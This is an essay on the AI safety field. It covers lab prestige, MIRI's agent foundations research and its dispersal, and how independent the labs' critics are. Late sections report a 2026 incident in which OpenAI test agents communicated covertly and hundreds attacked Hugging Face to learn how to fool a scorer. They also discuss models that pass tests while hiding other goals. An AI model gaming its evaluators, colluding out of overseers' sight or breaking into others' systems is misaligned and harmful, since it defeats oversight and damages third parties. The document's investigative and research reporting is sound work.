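1. At OpenAI, Amodei co-led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. He pushed to build the larger model as fast as possible when some colleagues wanted to go gradually.
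2. In January 2020 he and others published research showing how performance improves with more data, computing power and model size. Most of Anthropic's seven founders were among its authors, and it showed competitors what to do.
3. Google and others invested heavily only after ChatGPT, so the race was not inevitable. The critic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought such a product forward by at least a few years.
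4. Anthropic then became another competitor. It also lobbied to weaken SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, by removing the state's power to enforce it before harm occurred.

The critic admitted that this case was one-sided, but the first step is still a serious problem for the argument for presence inside labs. Amodei was exactly the kind of person who, by that argument, should be inside a lab, and he used his position to speed up the work. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic's researchers played a meaningful part in accelerating AI.

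The main reply in the comments was that the world would be worse if the leading models had been built by people who didn't worry about AI risk. The commenter added that if companies had begun scaling up language models later, they would have had faster chips, so progress would have been more sudden and researchers would have had less time to study each generation. The critic answered that the race itself had driven investment in chips, and did not know how to model the combined effect.

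Another commenter argued that one more safety researcher adds a lot to safety and almost nothing to the speed of the race, because companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI and the field spends less than $200 million on safety. This is a good defense of an ordinary recruit, but not of people who, like Amodei, decide what a lab builds.

A third asked for fewer accusations and better proof of each.

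The critic and the main respondent eventually agreed that they differed on whether researchers could learn to make current systems safe by working closely with them. The respondent believed they could, which would make the labs the natural place to do the work. If the critic's doubts are right, good intentions inside a lab achieve little.

The critic had also complained that 80,000 Hours still recommended Anthropic to talented engineers. Shlegeris pointed out that its job board lists only Anthropic posts at least loosely related to safety. The critic added this to the article but replied that people hired for safety can end up working on products or capabilities. 80,000 Hours has also heard of companies suggesting that applicants for safety jobs try out for other roles.

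Nobody has published a count of people who joined a lab because of this advice. The advice cannot have started the trend, because Evan Hubinger left MIRI for Anthropic five months before its first version came out.

### Whose ranking?

By 2022 the rise of machine learning was changing who counted as an alignment researcher. In October of that year, Oliver Habryka complained in a message, which Lightcone later published, that people increasingly treated skill in machine learning as skill in alignment. He felt that his social circle was adopting the status ranking of machine-learning researchers, which he distrusted because it seemed to him "quite well-optimized to cause human extinction".

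He also thought people had started doing research for appearances. A project that counted as both alignment and AI progress brought more credibility, especially among effective altruists. He suspected a substantial share of alignment researchers mainly wanted the field to look legitimate.

Habryka gave reasons to discount his own complaint. He read enough machine learning to follow almost any conversation between researchers, but he felt threatened by the change, and so did people he respected. He also suspected that this complaint, like his other doubts about the Berkeley scene, came simply from disliking how professional the scene was becoming.

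That may be so, but it doesn't make him wrong about the ranking. It gives more reason to doubt his view that the change was bad. A field that now works mostly on neural networks should respect people who understand them, and MIRI had given up its own attempt at an alternative. He saw the field adopt the standards the labs already used for hiring.

Other messages in the same collection suggest that OpenAI had defenders in the community. Habryka wrote that influential people had asked him to delete LessWrong posts on several topics, or to act against their writers. One topic was the claim that OpenAI did not take alignment very seriously. He thought their usual motive was reputation, and none of them had argued with the posts first. In January 2023 his colleague Ben Pace named OpenAI and Anthropic among the main projects using the community's resources without sharing the values he cared about.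 Groups that did share them, such as MIRI and CFAR, had closed or lacked support. These are the impressions of two people who disliked the labs, but their complaints are still evidence that the labs had prestige.

### How could anyone measure esteem?

Researchers could measure esteem in at least five ways, but very little of the data is public.

| Measure | Public data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
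| Share of job offers that people accept | None for safety researchers | Pay affects the choice too |
| Applications per place | Ryan Kidd's estimates: about 2% of applicants get into Anthropic's fellowship, 7% into MATS | Depends on advertising and on how easy it is to apply |
| Citations | No comparison of the labs with the Berkeley groups | Labs have larger teams and better models |
| Mentors' employers | Individual cases, such as Hubinger; no count over time | Labs may simply have more staff to spare |
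| Surveys of where researchers want to work | None; MATS asks alumni where they do work | People may name whatever sounds respectable |

Kidd's estimates, the only ones that compare a lab with a Berkeley group, imply about 50 applicants per place for Anthropic's fellowship and about 14 for MATS. This fits the idea that newcomers prefer the lab, but many probably apply to both, and some may want the fellowship for its salary or computing power.

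The best test would be to find people who had offers from both Anthropic and METR in the same year and record which they took. Because the two organizations' advertised salaries now largely overlap, equity would be the main financial difference. METR must already know what some of these people chose.

### How the labs lost standing

A lab can lose its public reputation without losing the esteem of researchers, and vice versa. Customers and voters judge a lab by its products and by the news. Safety researchers also care whether it keeps its promises to its own staff and whether they could do honest work there.

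OpenAI lost standing with safety researchers first. Its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, accusing him of dishonesty, and he returned within days after employees threatened to leave. According to 80,000 Hours, the company used financial pressure to make departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it or mention that the agreements existed, and stopped in May 2024 after a public outcry. Its Superalignment team broke up that spring, and OpenAI later began a legal effort to loosen its nonprofit's control over the business.

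Anthropic seems to have gained much of the esteem that OpenAI lost, and Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. 80,000 Hours reported that AI Lab Watch, a site that scores companies on how they handle extreme risks, ranked Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with Meta and Microsoft far behind. A scandal at one San Francisco lab could therefore make a job at the other look better.

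Anthropic has had its own embarrassments, several of which Carlsmith lists in a footnote. It too used secret non-disparagement agreements, which it has since dropped. It revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it promises to take as its models become more capable, and critics said the changes weakened its safety commitments. Some early investors seem to have understood that it would not push the frontier of AI, which it now does. Carlsmith thought the secret agreements were bad and the policy changes possibly reasonable, and he joined the company anyway. He also accepted that Anthropic might already be taking too much of the field's talent, and that one more person joining could feed "bad status dynamics".

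In 2026 staff resigned from both labs in protest, and both disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. These events clearly damaged the labs' public reputations, but there is no public measure of whether fewer safety researchers now want to work there. The late-June copy of Anthropic's advertisement gave the number of open jobs at the company as 400, but not the number of applicants.

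## What became of independent theoretical research?

Large models drew experimenters to the labs, but MIRI's theorists did not need such models for their work. Their agent foundations programme needed mathematicians and years of patient work, and no San Francisco lab took it over when MIRI parted with the team in June 2024. Abram Demski, one of the team's best-known members, has continued his work with grants and donations. How much the field lost depends partly on what the team could have achieved, which in turn depends on the problems it was working on.

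### A reasoner inside its own world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the programme through two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. His mind can hold the whole game, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same stuff as everything else in it, and can alter herself.

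Theorists understand agents like Alexei well. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an ideal one, called AIXI, which considers every computable world that could be producing what it sees, gives more weight to worlds that a shorter program can describe, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. But AIXI is itself uncomputable, so none of the worlds it considers could contain it. Any real machine is, like Emmy, part of the world it has to reason about.

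Emmy's first difficulty is knowing her world. Standard probabilistic reasoning starts with a list of possible worlds and rules out those that conflict with the evidence. Its guarantees depend on the true world being on the list. Emmy can't store a complete description of a world that is bigger than she is, so the true one is never on her list. She has to use rough models, and a better model may not include the things she cares about. People have the same problem in a mild form, since nothing they value appears in a description of quarks.

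She also has trouble choosing. Suppose she can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and cares only about money. If she knows herself well enough to be certain she will take the $10, taking the $5 has probability zero, and the usual formula for what she would get by taking the $5 divides zero by zero.

A simple program has a worse problem. It searches for proofs about what each choice would earn. If it finds a proof that the $5 earns more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. It receives whichever bill it picks. Let P be the statement "if the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing."

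1. Suppose there is a proof of P. Given enough time, the program finds it and takes the $5.
2. P is then true. The first half holds because the program gets $5. The second half holds because the program does not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
3. So a proof of P would make P true, and the program can prove that this is so.
4. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, covers exactly this case. If you can prove that a proof of P would make P true, you can prove P. In symbols, □(□P → P) → □P, where □ means "it is provable that".
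5. Hence there is a proof of P. The program finds it and takes the $5.

More computing time does not help, because the program finds the proof through its long search. Demski and Garrabrant do not expect future AI systems to work like this program. They argue that the question "what would happen if I did something else?" has no agreed meaning for a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about.

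#### Goals that survive self-improvement

Emmy may also want to improve herself or build a smarter successor, and to be sure the result will still pursue her goals. She can't check this by predicting everything it will do, because it is supposed to think of things she can't. People handle a small version of this problem when they plan a driving route to a new city and trust their later selves to deal with the details.

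Formalizing an agent's trust in its successor is hard. An agent that trusts its successor because it trusts its own reasoning runs into Löb's theorem and ends up with inconsistent beliefs. An agent that trusts without a reason may put off a task forever, because it can always expect its later self to do it. A property "tiles" if an agent that has it would choose to keep it when changing itself or building a successor. By 2019 theorists had proved tiling results only for limited kinds of agent, such as those that stop looking once they find an option that is good enough.

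A system that searches very hard for the best-scoring action tends to find one where the score is wrong. To reduce this risk, Jessica Taylor, who joined MIRI after a workshop in 2015, proposed the "quantilizer." It starts with a set of actions that people trust, discards all but the top-scoring fraction f, and picks one of those left at random. If the score overrates the trusted actions by at most c on average, it overrates the chosen one by at most c/f on average. With an average error of 0.01 and the top 1% of actions, the limit is 1. A larger fraction is safer but less effective. But a quantilizer has no particular reason to make its successors quantilizers too, so the protection could disappear after one round of self-improvement.

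Demski and Garrabrant's remaining problem is the closest to what the labs do. When developers search a huge number of possible programs for one that performs well, they may find one with goals of its own that behaves well only until testing is over. Suppose they want a program that only ever prints 1. Some programs of the same length print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. The longest such wait grows faster with program length than any computable function, so no practical amount of testing can rule out every bad program. An engineer could fairly answer that nobody needs absolute certainty, but this limit is still a good reason to want theory alongside tests.

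### The price of a digit of pi

Emmy's limits also leave her unsure of things that follow from what she already knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the 87,653rd digit of pi as an example. You can learn whether it is a 7 by calculation alone, and until you do, 10% is a sensible probability to give it.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow that guess. It requires you to be at least as sure of a conclusion as of anything that implies it. If the digit is a 7, that is a fact of arithmetic, so every true statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, implies it. You would then have to be as sure of the digit as you are that 1 + 1 = 2.

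Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 50 cents means the reasoner thinks the statement has a 50% chance of being true. Each day the reasoner sets new prices and has to buy and sell at them. Meanwhile a slow process, such as a community of mathematicians checking one another's proofs, keeps publishing theorems.

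Traders try to profit from bad prices. A trader here is a procedure that looks at the price history each day and decides what to buy and sell. Two rules limit it:

- It has to be efficient. The time it takes on day n can grow only as fast as some fixed power of n.
- Its orders have to change smoothly as prices change. Otherwise a statement such as "my own price is below 50 cents" would have no workable price. Below 50 cents it would be true and every trader would buy, while at 50 cents or above it would be false and every trader would sell.

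A trader exploits the market if its losses could never exceed some fixed amount while its gains could grow without limit. To check this, you calculate what its holdings would be worth each day under every outcome consistent with the theorems published so far. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 20, the trader has risked $10. From then on it gains 50 cents a day for as long as the price stays at 50 cents.

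The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader can exploit the market. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can set prices that meet it. For any one trader, there are prices at which it would choose not to trade. The program combines more and more traders into one, and each day it looks for prices at which the combined trader would choose not to trade.

Take a series of statements that particular digits of pi are 7s, with each digit much further out than the one before. The statements are quick to write down, but the digits take longer and longer to calculate. Assume also that no efficient method can predict which of them are 7s.

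Suppose the market kept pricing new statements in the series at 7 cents. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader that bought 100 shares, one per statement, would spend $7 and get back about $10. To limit its risk, the trader waits until someone has calculated the earlier digit before it buys again, so it never holds more than one share's worth of unsettled bets. It might lose money at first, but its total losses are limited, while its profits would eventually grow without limit. The criterion rules this out, so the market cannot keep pricing new statements at 7 cents, or at any other price clearly below 10.

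If the price were 13 cents, the trader would sell instead, taking in $13 for every 100 shares and paying out about $10. The price of each new statement therefore has to settle near 10 cents. Once someone has calculated the digit, the price goes to $1 or to zero.

The same rule also means that if an efficient method keeps producing true statements, the market comes to price them near $1 long before anyone proves them. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who began to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's new formulas without proof after verifying enough of the earlier ones. A market that meets the criterion also comes to trust its later prices over its current ones, which is a small step towards solving Emmy's problem of trusting her future self.

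*Logical Induction* (2016) describes its own method as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The method wastes computing time and does not decide what is worth thinking about. Its prices, which serve as probabilities, become sensible only eventually, with no useful bound on how long that takes. A shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), again presents the method as only a partial solution.

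### Why a lab has little reason to pay for this

Demski and Garrabrant compared agent foundations to science and most other alignment research to engineering. An engineer works backwards from what a system has to do, whereas they started with something that confused them and hoped that understanding it would eventually make the alignment problem more manageable. They couldn't say which system their work would help or when.

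The work is slow. Benya Fallenstein wrote up the problem of the $5 and $10 bills in 2013, and it was still open when Demski and Garrabrant described it six years later. In 2026, Demski's main project was still about how one agent can trust itself, which he considers a simpler but already difficult version of the problem of people trusting AI.

Few people can do independent theoretical research. Demski told MATS applicants that their fit for his project was roughly their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill. A strong mathematician with no philosophical skill might prove theorems without being able to tell which ones mattered.

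Theoretical research costs little by a lab's standards, since the main expense is salaries, so OpenAI or Anthropic could easily afford a few theorists. But they would gain little from it, because competitors can use a published theorem as easily as the company that paid for it. A company that expects very powerful AI within a few years also wants results it can use on its next model. Research with no deadline better suits a university or a patient donor. MIRI funded such research until its leaders decided that time was running out.

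Demski hopes to be useful to engineers. If his research goes well, he expects it to produce advice on building systems like today's language models. He has tried to guess that advice so that other people can test it now.

### After MIRI

When MIRI announced that the team would leave, one LessWrong reader asked, "Do we know how Garrabrant, Demski, et al. are going to eat??"

In the summer of 2024, Demski said he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not found funding. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the discussions that led to the team's departure, and after that on grant applications and looking for work. He had opened a Patreon account to collect monthly payments from supporters, but did not expect it to become his main income. Readers told him to ask for more. One person had quickly taken the $500 tier, and another suggested adding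 one at $10,000 a month, which would pay a researcher's whole salary.

People inside and outside MIRI had advised him to keep doing roughly what he had been doing, and he agreed. He planned to work mainly on tiling, but he wanted to work in the open because MIRI's secrecy had left him feeling somewhat burned out. He wrote that there had always been an idea at MIRI that something would happen if the researchers came up with something good enough, but he had never known what. He also thought that secrecy had slowed the research because nobody outside could respond to it. Some people at MIRI, including Soares, had believed the opposite.

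#### A network with little money

Some of the former team's supporters set up AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, to give it somewhere to continue its work, and applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. One of the organisers later reported that the fund had given only relatively small amounts, that researchers would probably keep applying for funding separately, and that the work still had no proper institution.

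Money was one obstacle, and another was that the researchers had not settled on a leader or a common agenda, according to a supporter who had helped with the plans. A second commenter thought it would be a mistake to push them into a common agenda, because people doing this kind of work do better when they follow their own ideas and team up if those ideas happen to overlap. That may well be true, but working separately makes raising money harder, because there is no single group to which a donor can give a large grant.

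#### Demski in 2026

Demski reported in his January 2026 *Understanding Trust project update* that grants and donations had covered his work for 2025 and would cover 2026. He was asking for money for 2027 on Manifund, although he had enough to live on for longer than that.

He also reported what he had done with the money:

- He published two papers at ILIAD, a conference on the mathematics of alignment. In the 2024 paper, an agent has a special set of actions that change itself, and they always work as expected. In the 2025 paper, any action at all might disrupt the agent's thinking. Demski called this an incremental improvement, but it's closer to Emmy's situation, where nothing separates the machine that thinks from the world it acts on.
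- He took on four trainees through AI Safety Camp, a programme for newcomers, in the spring of 2025, and two of them became co-authors of the 2024 paper. Their weekly meetings continued after the programme ended and were open to others.
- He wrote a post every day in November 2025 at Inkhaven, a writing residency.
- He published his ideas for experiments on machine learning systems, and someone offered to try some of them.

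Recording the meetings was less successful. Demski had wanted to post videos explaining his agenda, but he disliked listening to himself talk and had no institute staff to edit the recordings, so they sat unedited for months.

Most of Demski's optimism came from *Condensation*, a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat, another former MIRI researcher. Demski hoped it would help define notions such as agency and alignment in a way that would still make sense after an agent had changed its whole picture of the world.

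Abram Demski's career since 2024 doesn't fit a move from Berkeley to San Francisco. He left a Berkeley nonprofit and did not join a lab. According to his MATS profile for applicants, he is a research scientist at AFFINE and would be in Grand Rapids, Michigan, about 2,000 miles from both cities, while mentoring trainees.

### Other places that do theory

Work on one of the four problems in *Embedded Agency* did move to a lab. Evan Hubinger wrote a 2019 analysis of the same problem with Garrabrant and others, describing how a trained system can end up with goals of its own, and he continued working on it at Anthropic. The move was easy because researchers could study the problem with experiments, but nobody has found an equally obvious experiment for the problem of the $5 and $10 bills.

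Among the Berkeley nonprofits, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) does the work closest to MIRI's earlier research. Its founder, Paul Christiano, had worked on the same problem as *Logical Induction*, which cites a 2014 paper of his among the earlier attempts. ARC, however, studies trained neural networks and looks for a formal way to explain why they behave as they do.

Timaeus, a nonprofit founded in 2023, also applies mathematics to trained networks. It uses singular learning theory, which relates the geometry of a network's possible settings to what the network learns during training.

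Universities also support some theoretical research. The Center for Human-Compatible AI grew out of a Berkeley research group that proposed treating alignment as a game in which a machine tries to help a person while working out what the person wants. Demski and Garrabrant illustrated a difficulty with this idea by comparing the machine to someone trying to help a toddler. The toddler's wishes may make no sense to the helper, who can make the toddler seem to want almost anything by choosing questions carefully.

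Government money is newer. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside researchers. It invited proposals for experimental work and for research in fields such as complexity theory, game theory and learning theory. Anthropic was among its backers, so a San Francisco lab does fund some outside theory. Contributing to a shared fund makes sense for a lab that would not hire a theorist, because other backers split the cost and outside experts choose the projects.

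Theoretical research has continued outside the labs, but most of it now starts from the systems that companies build. Far fewer people work on Demski's question of how a reasoner could justifiably trust a smarter version of itself.

### How much did the field lose?

For the former MIRI team, the change looks like this:

| | At MIRI | Since June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People | A salaried team in one organisation | Independent researchers, some of them linked through AFFINE |
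| Money | MIRI's general budget | Small grants to AFFINE, and separate grants and donations to individuals |
| Published work | Logical induction (2016), *Embedded Agency* (2019), Garrabrant's framework for describing agents (2020) | Demski's two ILIAD papers, Eisenstat's theory of concepts |

The table is a rough guide. MIRI kept some of its research private, so its published work understates what its staff did. Any two years of results would also look thin beside eight years of MIRI's.

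#### The case that the capacity has gone

A group can do work that its members could not do separately. "Logical Induction" had five authors, all at MIRI, and required a stock-market analogy, an algorithm and a long series of proofs. Demski now has co-authors whom he has trained for a few months, but he also has to raise his own money, edit his videos and find students.

Recruitment may matter more than output. In 2014 a young mathematician could apply to MIRI and be paid to think about these problems for years. The closest equivalent now is a few months with Demski through MATS or AI Safety Camp. No organisation hires people to continue the work afterwards, so nobody is in line to replace the older researchers if they stop.

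The supporter who drafted an open letter against MIRI's decision also worried about losing people with theoretical expertise. AI systems may soon be able to do a great deal of research, which could speed up slow theoretical programmes. Somebody would still have to know which questions to ask and whether the answers meant anything. If the people with that knowledge have moved on by then, the field will miss the opportunity. This is the best argument for keeping a small team going even if you think its current progress is too slow.

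#### The case that the capacity only dispersed

Demski's record supports this view. Since leaving MIRI, he has published a paper at each of the two ILIAD conferences, trained newcomers, and explained his ideas in public far more than he could there. If he is right that secrecy slowed the research, leaving may have helped it.

Independence had other advantages, which persuaded the supporter with the open letter not to publish it. Another reader pointed out that MIRI was becoming a campaign group, and that donors who disliked its politics might now fund the mathematical research.

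This account relies too heavily on Demski. He co-wrote the programme's best-known introduction, so he is probably among the easiest members of the team to fund, and even he spent the summer of 2024 without an income. AFFINE's small grants better indicate what a less famous theorist could expect. "Dispersed" describes the established researchers fairly well, but it leaves out people who would have joined the team had it continued.

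#### The case that there was little to lose

MIRI's leaders had strong reason to believe in this work, and Soares had co-written *Logical Induction* with four others. He and Yudkowsky probably had good cause when they stopped expecting results in time.

The research record gives them some support. After more than ten years, the programme's best result was an algorithm that nobody could use, and its central questions were still open. It had made those questions much clearer, which was its stated aim, but that progress may come too late to help if powerful AI is only a few years away.

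A reader who agreed with Soares and Yudkowsky about the work MIRI had been paying for still thought it wrong to extend their verdict to all theory. The reader was optimistic about four other lines of research:

- natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds would settle on the same basic concepts
- singular learning theory, the subject Timaeus works on
- computational mechanics, which asks how much of the past a system has to remember in order to predict the future
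- incomplete preferences, the study of agents that do not rank every pair of options

As far as the reader knew, Yudkowsky and Soares had paid attention only to their own programme. If so, their pessimism is well informed about that programme but much less so about other theoretical research. The reply defends theory in general but concedes the point about the team that MIRI let go.

The "little to lose" case is strongest if you share MIRI's view of how little time is left. Soares and Yudkowsky claimed only that the answers would probably come too late, not that the questions were meaningless or unanswerable. Someone who expects powerful AI in thirty years, or who thinks AI systems will soon speed up mathematics, could accept everything they said about the team's progress and still want to fund it. Keeping work on these questions going would cost only a few salaries a year. So far, donors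 have funded Demski but not a team.

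## Who criticises the labs now, and how independent are they?

Demski can prove theorems without a lab's permission, but anyone studying how a lab behaves needs information that the lab mostly keeps to itself. Three groups criticise the labs in public. Outsiders, such as MIRI, writers on LessWrong and street protesters, cannot see unreleased models or internal records. Evaluators, such as METR and Redwood, study them with the lab's cooperation. Insiders work at a lab or have left one.

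Critics who know more usually have less freedom to publish it:

| | What they can know | What they may say | Who pays them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Released models, published documents, news, gossip | Almost anything | Donors, some of whom have invested in labs |
| Evaluators | Unreleased models and internal data, as far as the lab agrees | Their findings, minus what the lab may remove | Mostly donors, sometimes the lab |
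| Current staff | Whatever their job lets them see | Opinions, but little about their work | The lab, often partly in shares |
| Former staff | What they knew on the day they left | Opinions, but not trade secrets | New employers or savings; many still hold shares |

### Outsiders

In January 2023, when Oliver Habryka was closing the Lightcone Offices, he told their members why he distrusted Anthropic, then about two years old. His summary of the company's plan, which Lightcone later published, has three steps:

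1. Anthropic's leaders are the good guys.
2. By doing a lot of research that makes AI more capable, they will get a seat at the table when AI becomes really dangerous.
3. They will then behave better than the other people at the table, and somehow this will decide whether AI goes well or badly.

Habryka did not think the plan was bound to fail, but everything in it depended on the first step, and he could barely tell the moral character of Anthropic's leaders from that of FTX's. Many effective altruists had trusted Sam Bankman-Fried until about two months earlier. Without trust in its leaders, Habryka wrote, Anthropic was only one more competitor in an arms race. Bankman-Fried had also led a large investment in Anthropic in 2022.

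Habryka had no evidence of misconduct at Anthropic and did not claim any. He could have said much the same about any company with likeable founders, which limits what the argument proves. But his complaint was that people outside the company could not check, and he didn't need inside information to make it. He had spent years in a community that overlapped with Anthropic's, and if he couldn't tell, most outsiders couldn't either.

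He also blamed his own side, because he thought people and ideas from AI alignment, effective altruism and the rationalist community had played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In October 2022 he had written that the field should probably try to delay AI development, even if that meant conflict with the companies doing it.

MIRI now campaigns for such a delay. Its lack of access to the labs does little to weaken its argument, which applies equally to well-run and careless labs, but leaves it poorly placed to say which labs are careless.

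The protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 had the same limitation and far less influence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, mostly earnest men. One protester carried a sign demanding a pause from anyone not "consistently candid". Few passers-by would have recognised the phrase, which came from the OpenAI board's explanation for dismissing Sam Altman in 2023. Nate Soares of MIRI spoke, as did Holly Elmore, who founded the US branch of the activist group PauseAI.

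Transformer blamed the small turnout partly on hedged demands, such as asking chief executives to promise to pause if everyone else did. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First thought protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres would draw far more people. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, feared that a movement that took on every issue would drop extinction risk, the issue it most needed to keep. He thought the field's best assets were its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both.

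Critics outside the labs can say almost anything, but their allies sometimes object. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, hired John Sherman to run its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house, and PauseAI, whose online forum the suspect had used, condemned the attack. Outside critics who describe the labs as a danger to everyone alive must now choose their words more carefully.

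### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, and admitted it the next day. Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI's staff did, although insiders usually know more than outsiders.

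OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to study how the agents had behaved. OpenAI (2026) announced the work on 29 July, the day the parties agreed on terms. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did it with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who was under contract to METR. On 26 August they published one joint report, and OpenAI published its own the same day. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, described the terms in detail:

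- **Questions.** They had seven to answer. Six closely resembled questions METR had proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour.
- **Dates.** OpenAI set the period from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI had already said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and that they went on compromising its own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not look into either.
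- **Time.** OpenAI first gave them two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for two days each time.
- **Data.** They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts showing the agents' actions and written reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.
- **Money.** METR does not take payment for such work. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.
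- **Publication.** The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of the work. OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public.

The agreement also barred the investigators from assessing several questions that matter for judging OpenAI: how well its safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had gone, whether the company had investigated properly and whether its planned fixes would help. The investigators also did not study how training had produced the behaviour.

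METR got a narrower investigation than it had wanted. Its proposal, reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, included tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs and asking whether the developer's remedies would deal with the cause. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, but that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

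#### What the access bought

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had been communicating, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, whereas press accounts commonly described the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. Outsiders could not have established the agents' aim without the transcripts.

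The investigators depended on OpenAI for data, and sometimes it gave them too little at first. For the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that the company had found by searching for signs of the attack. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200, selected by a simpler, broader search. Greenblatt and his colleagues praised the company for this. They could not question the main model behind the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

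The investigators also depended on an OpenAI model to read the transcripts. Three people with six days would each have had to read about 70 transcripts a day, many of them millions of words long, so they gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been running the same model. It made mistakes that took some time to catch, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it did not say clearly that an agent had been acting deceptively. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but could not rule it out.

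OpenAI's editing seems to have done less damage. The private version of the report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also cut some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators state at the top of the report that, apart from the cuts they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

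Wijk and colleagues wrote in a footnote that METR's work relies on good relationships with companies, and that they were conscious they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. Both considerations affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing on cuts, though they stood by their substantive claims.

An evaluator that admits this is easier to trust than one that doesn't, but the admission also shows that a lab can influence an evaluator without threatening it. METR needs labs to keep giving it access, so it has a reason to be considerate even towards a lab that behaves well. That incentive probably affected tone and emphasis more than the findings, since OpenAI is unlikely to have welcomed the finding that hundreds of its agents had joined an attack on another company.

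Cotra was blunter in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, where she stressed that she was not speaking for her employer. She called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last one people get.

A LessWrong reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI alone for what they saw as extremely restrictive terms, and objected to the company taking full credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted full editorial independence and the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has in plane crash investigations. They thought governments should consider requiring this by law after serious incidents if companies would not grant it.

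The August terms were still better than those METR had accepted from OpenAI in June. METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before the attack. It had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had each given METR access to their most capable internal models for the pilot of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A lab may find it harder to refuse METR when three competitors have agreed.

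### What employees can say

OpenAI's secret non-disparagement agreements could make criticising the company very expensive. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing staff who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he resigned, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and the company dropped the terms and released most former staff from their promises. But such a threat can keep people quiet even if it is never carried out. Because the agreements were secret, readers could not tell whether a former employee who stayed quiet had no complaints or had signed one. Anthropic had used secret agreements too, so silence from its former staff was also poor evidence that they were content.

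AI lab employees have spoken out in growing numbers. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI firms signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter on the speed of AI development.

Even if all 373 safety staff in Glass.ai's count had signed the later letter, about two-thirds of the names would belong to other people. Signing with a thousand colleagues is much safer than resigning, so a signature is weaker evidence of how strongly someone feels.

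Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, which means he gave up money. Within days, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower development of the most advanced models. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) linked the essay to the departures from Anthropic. The timing fits that link, but Amodei also had the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's own incidents and the July letter to respond to.

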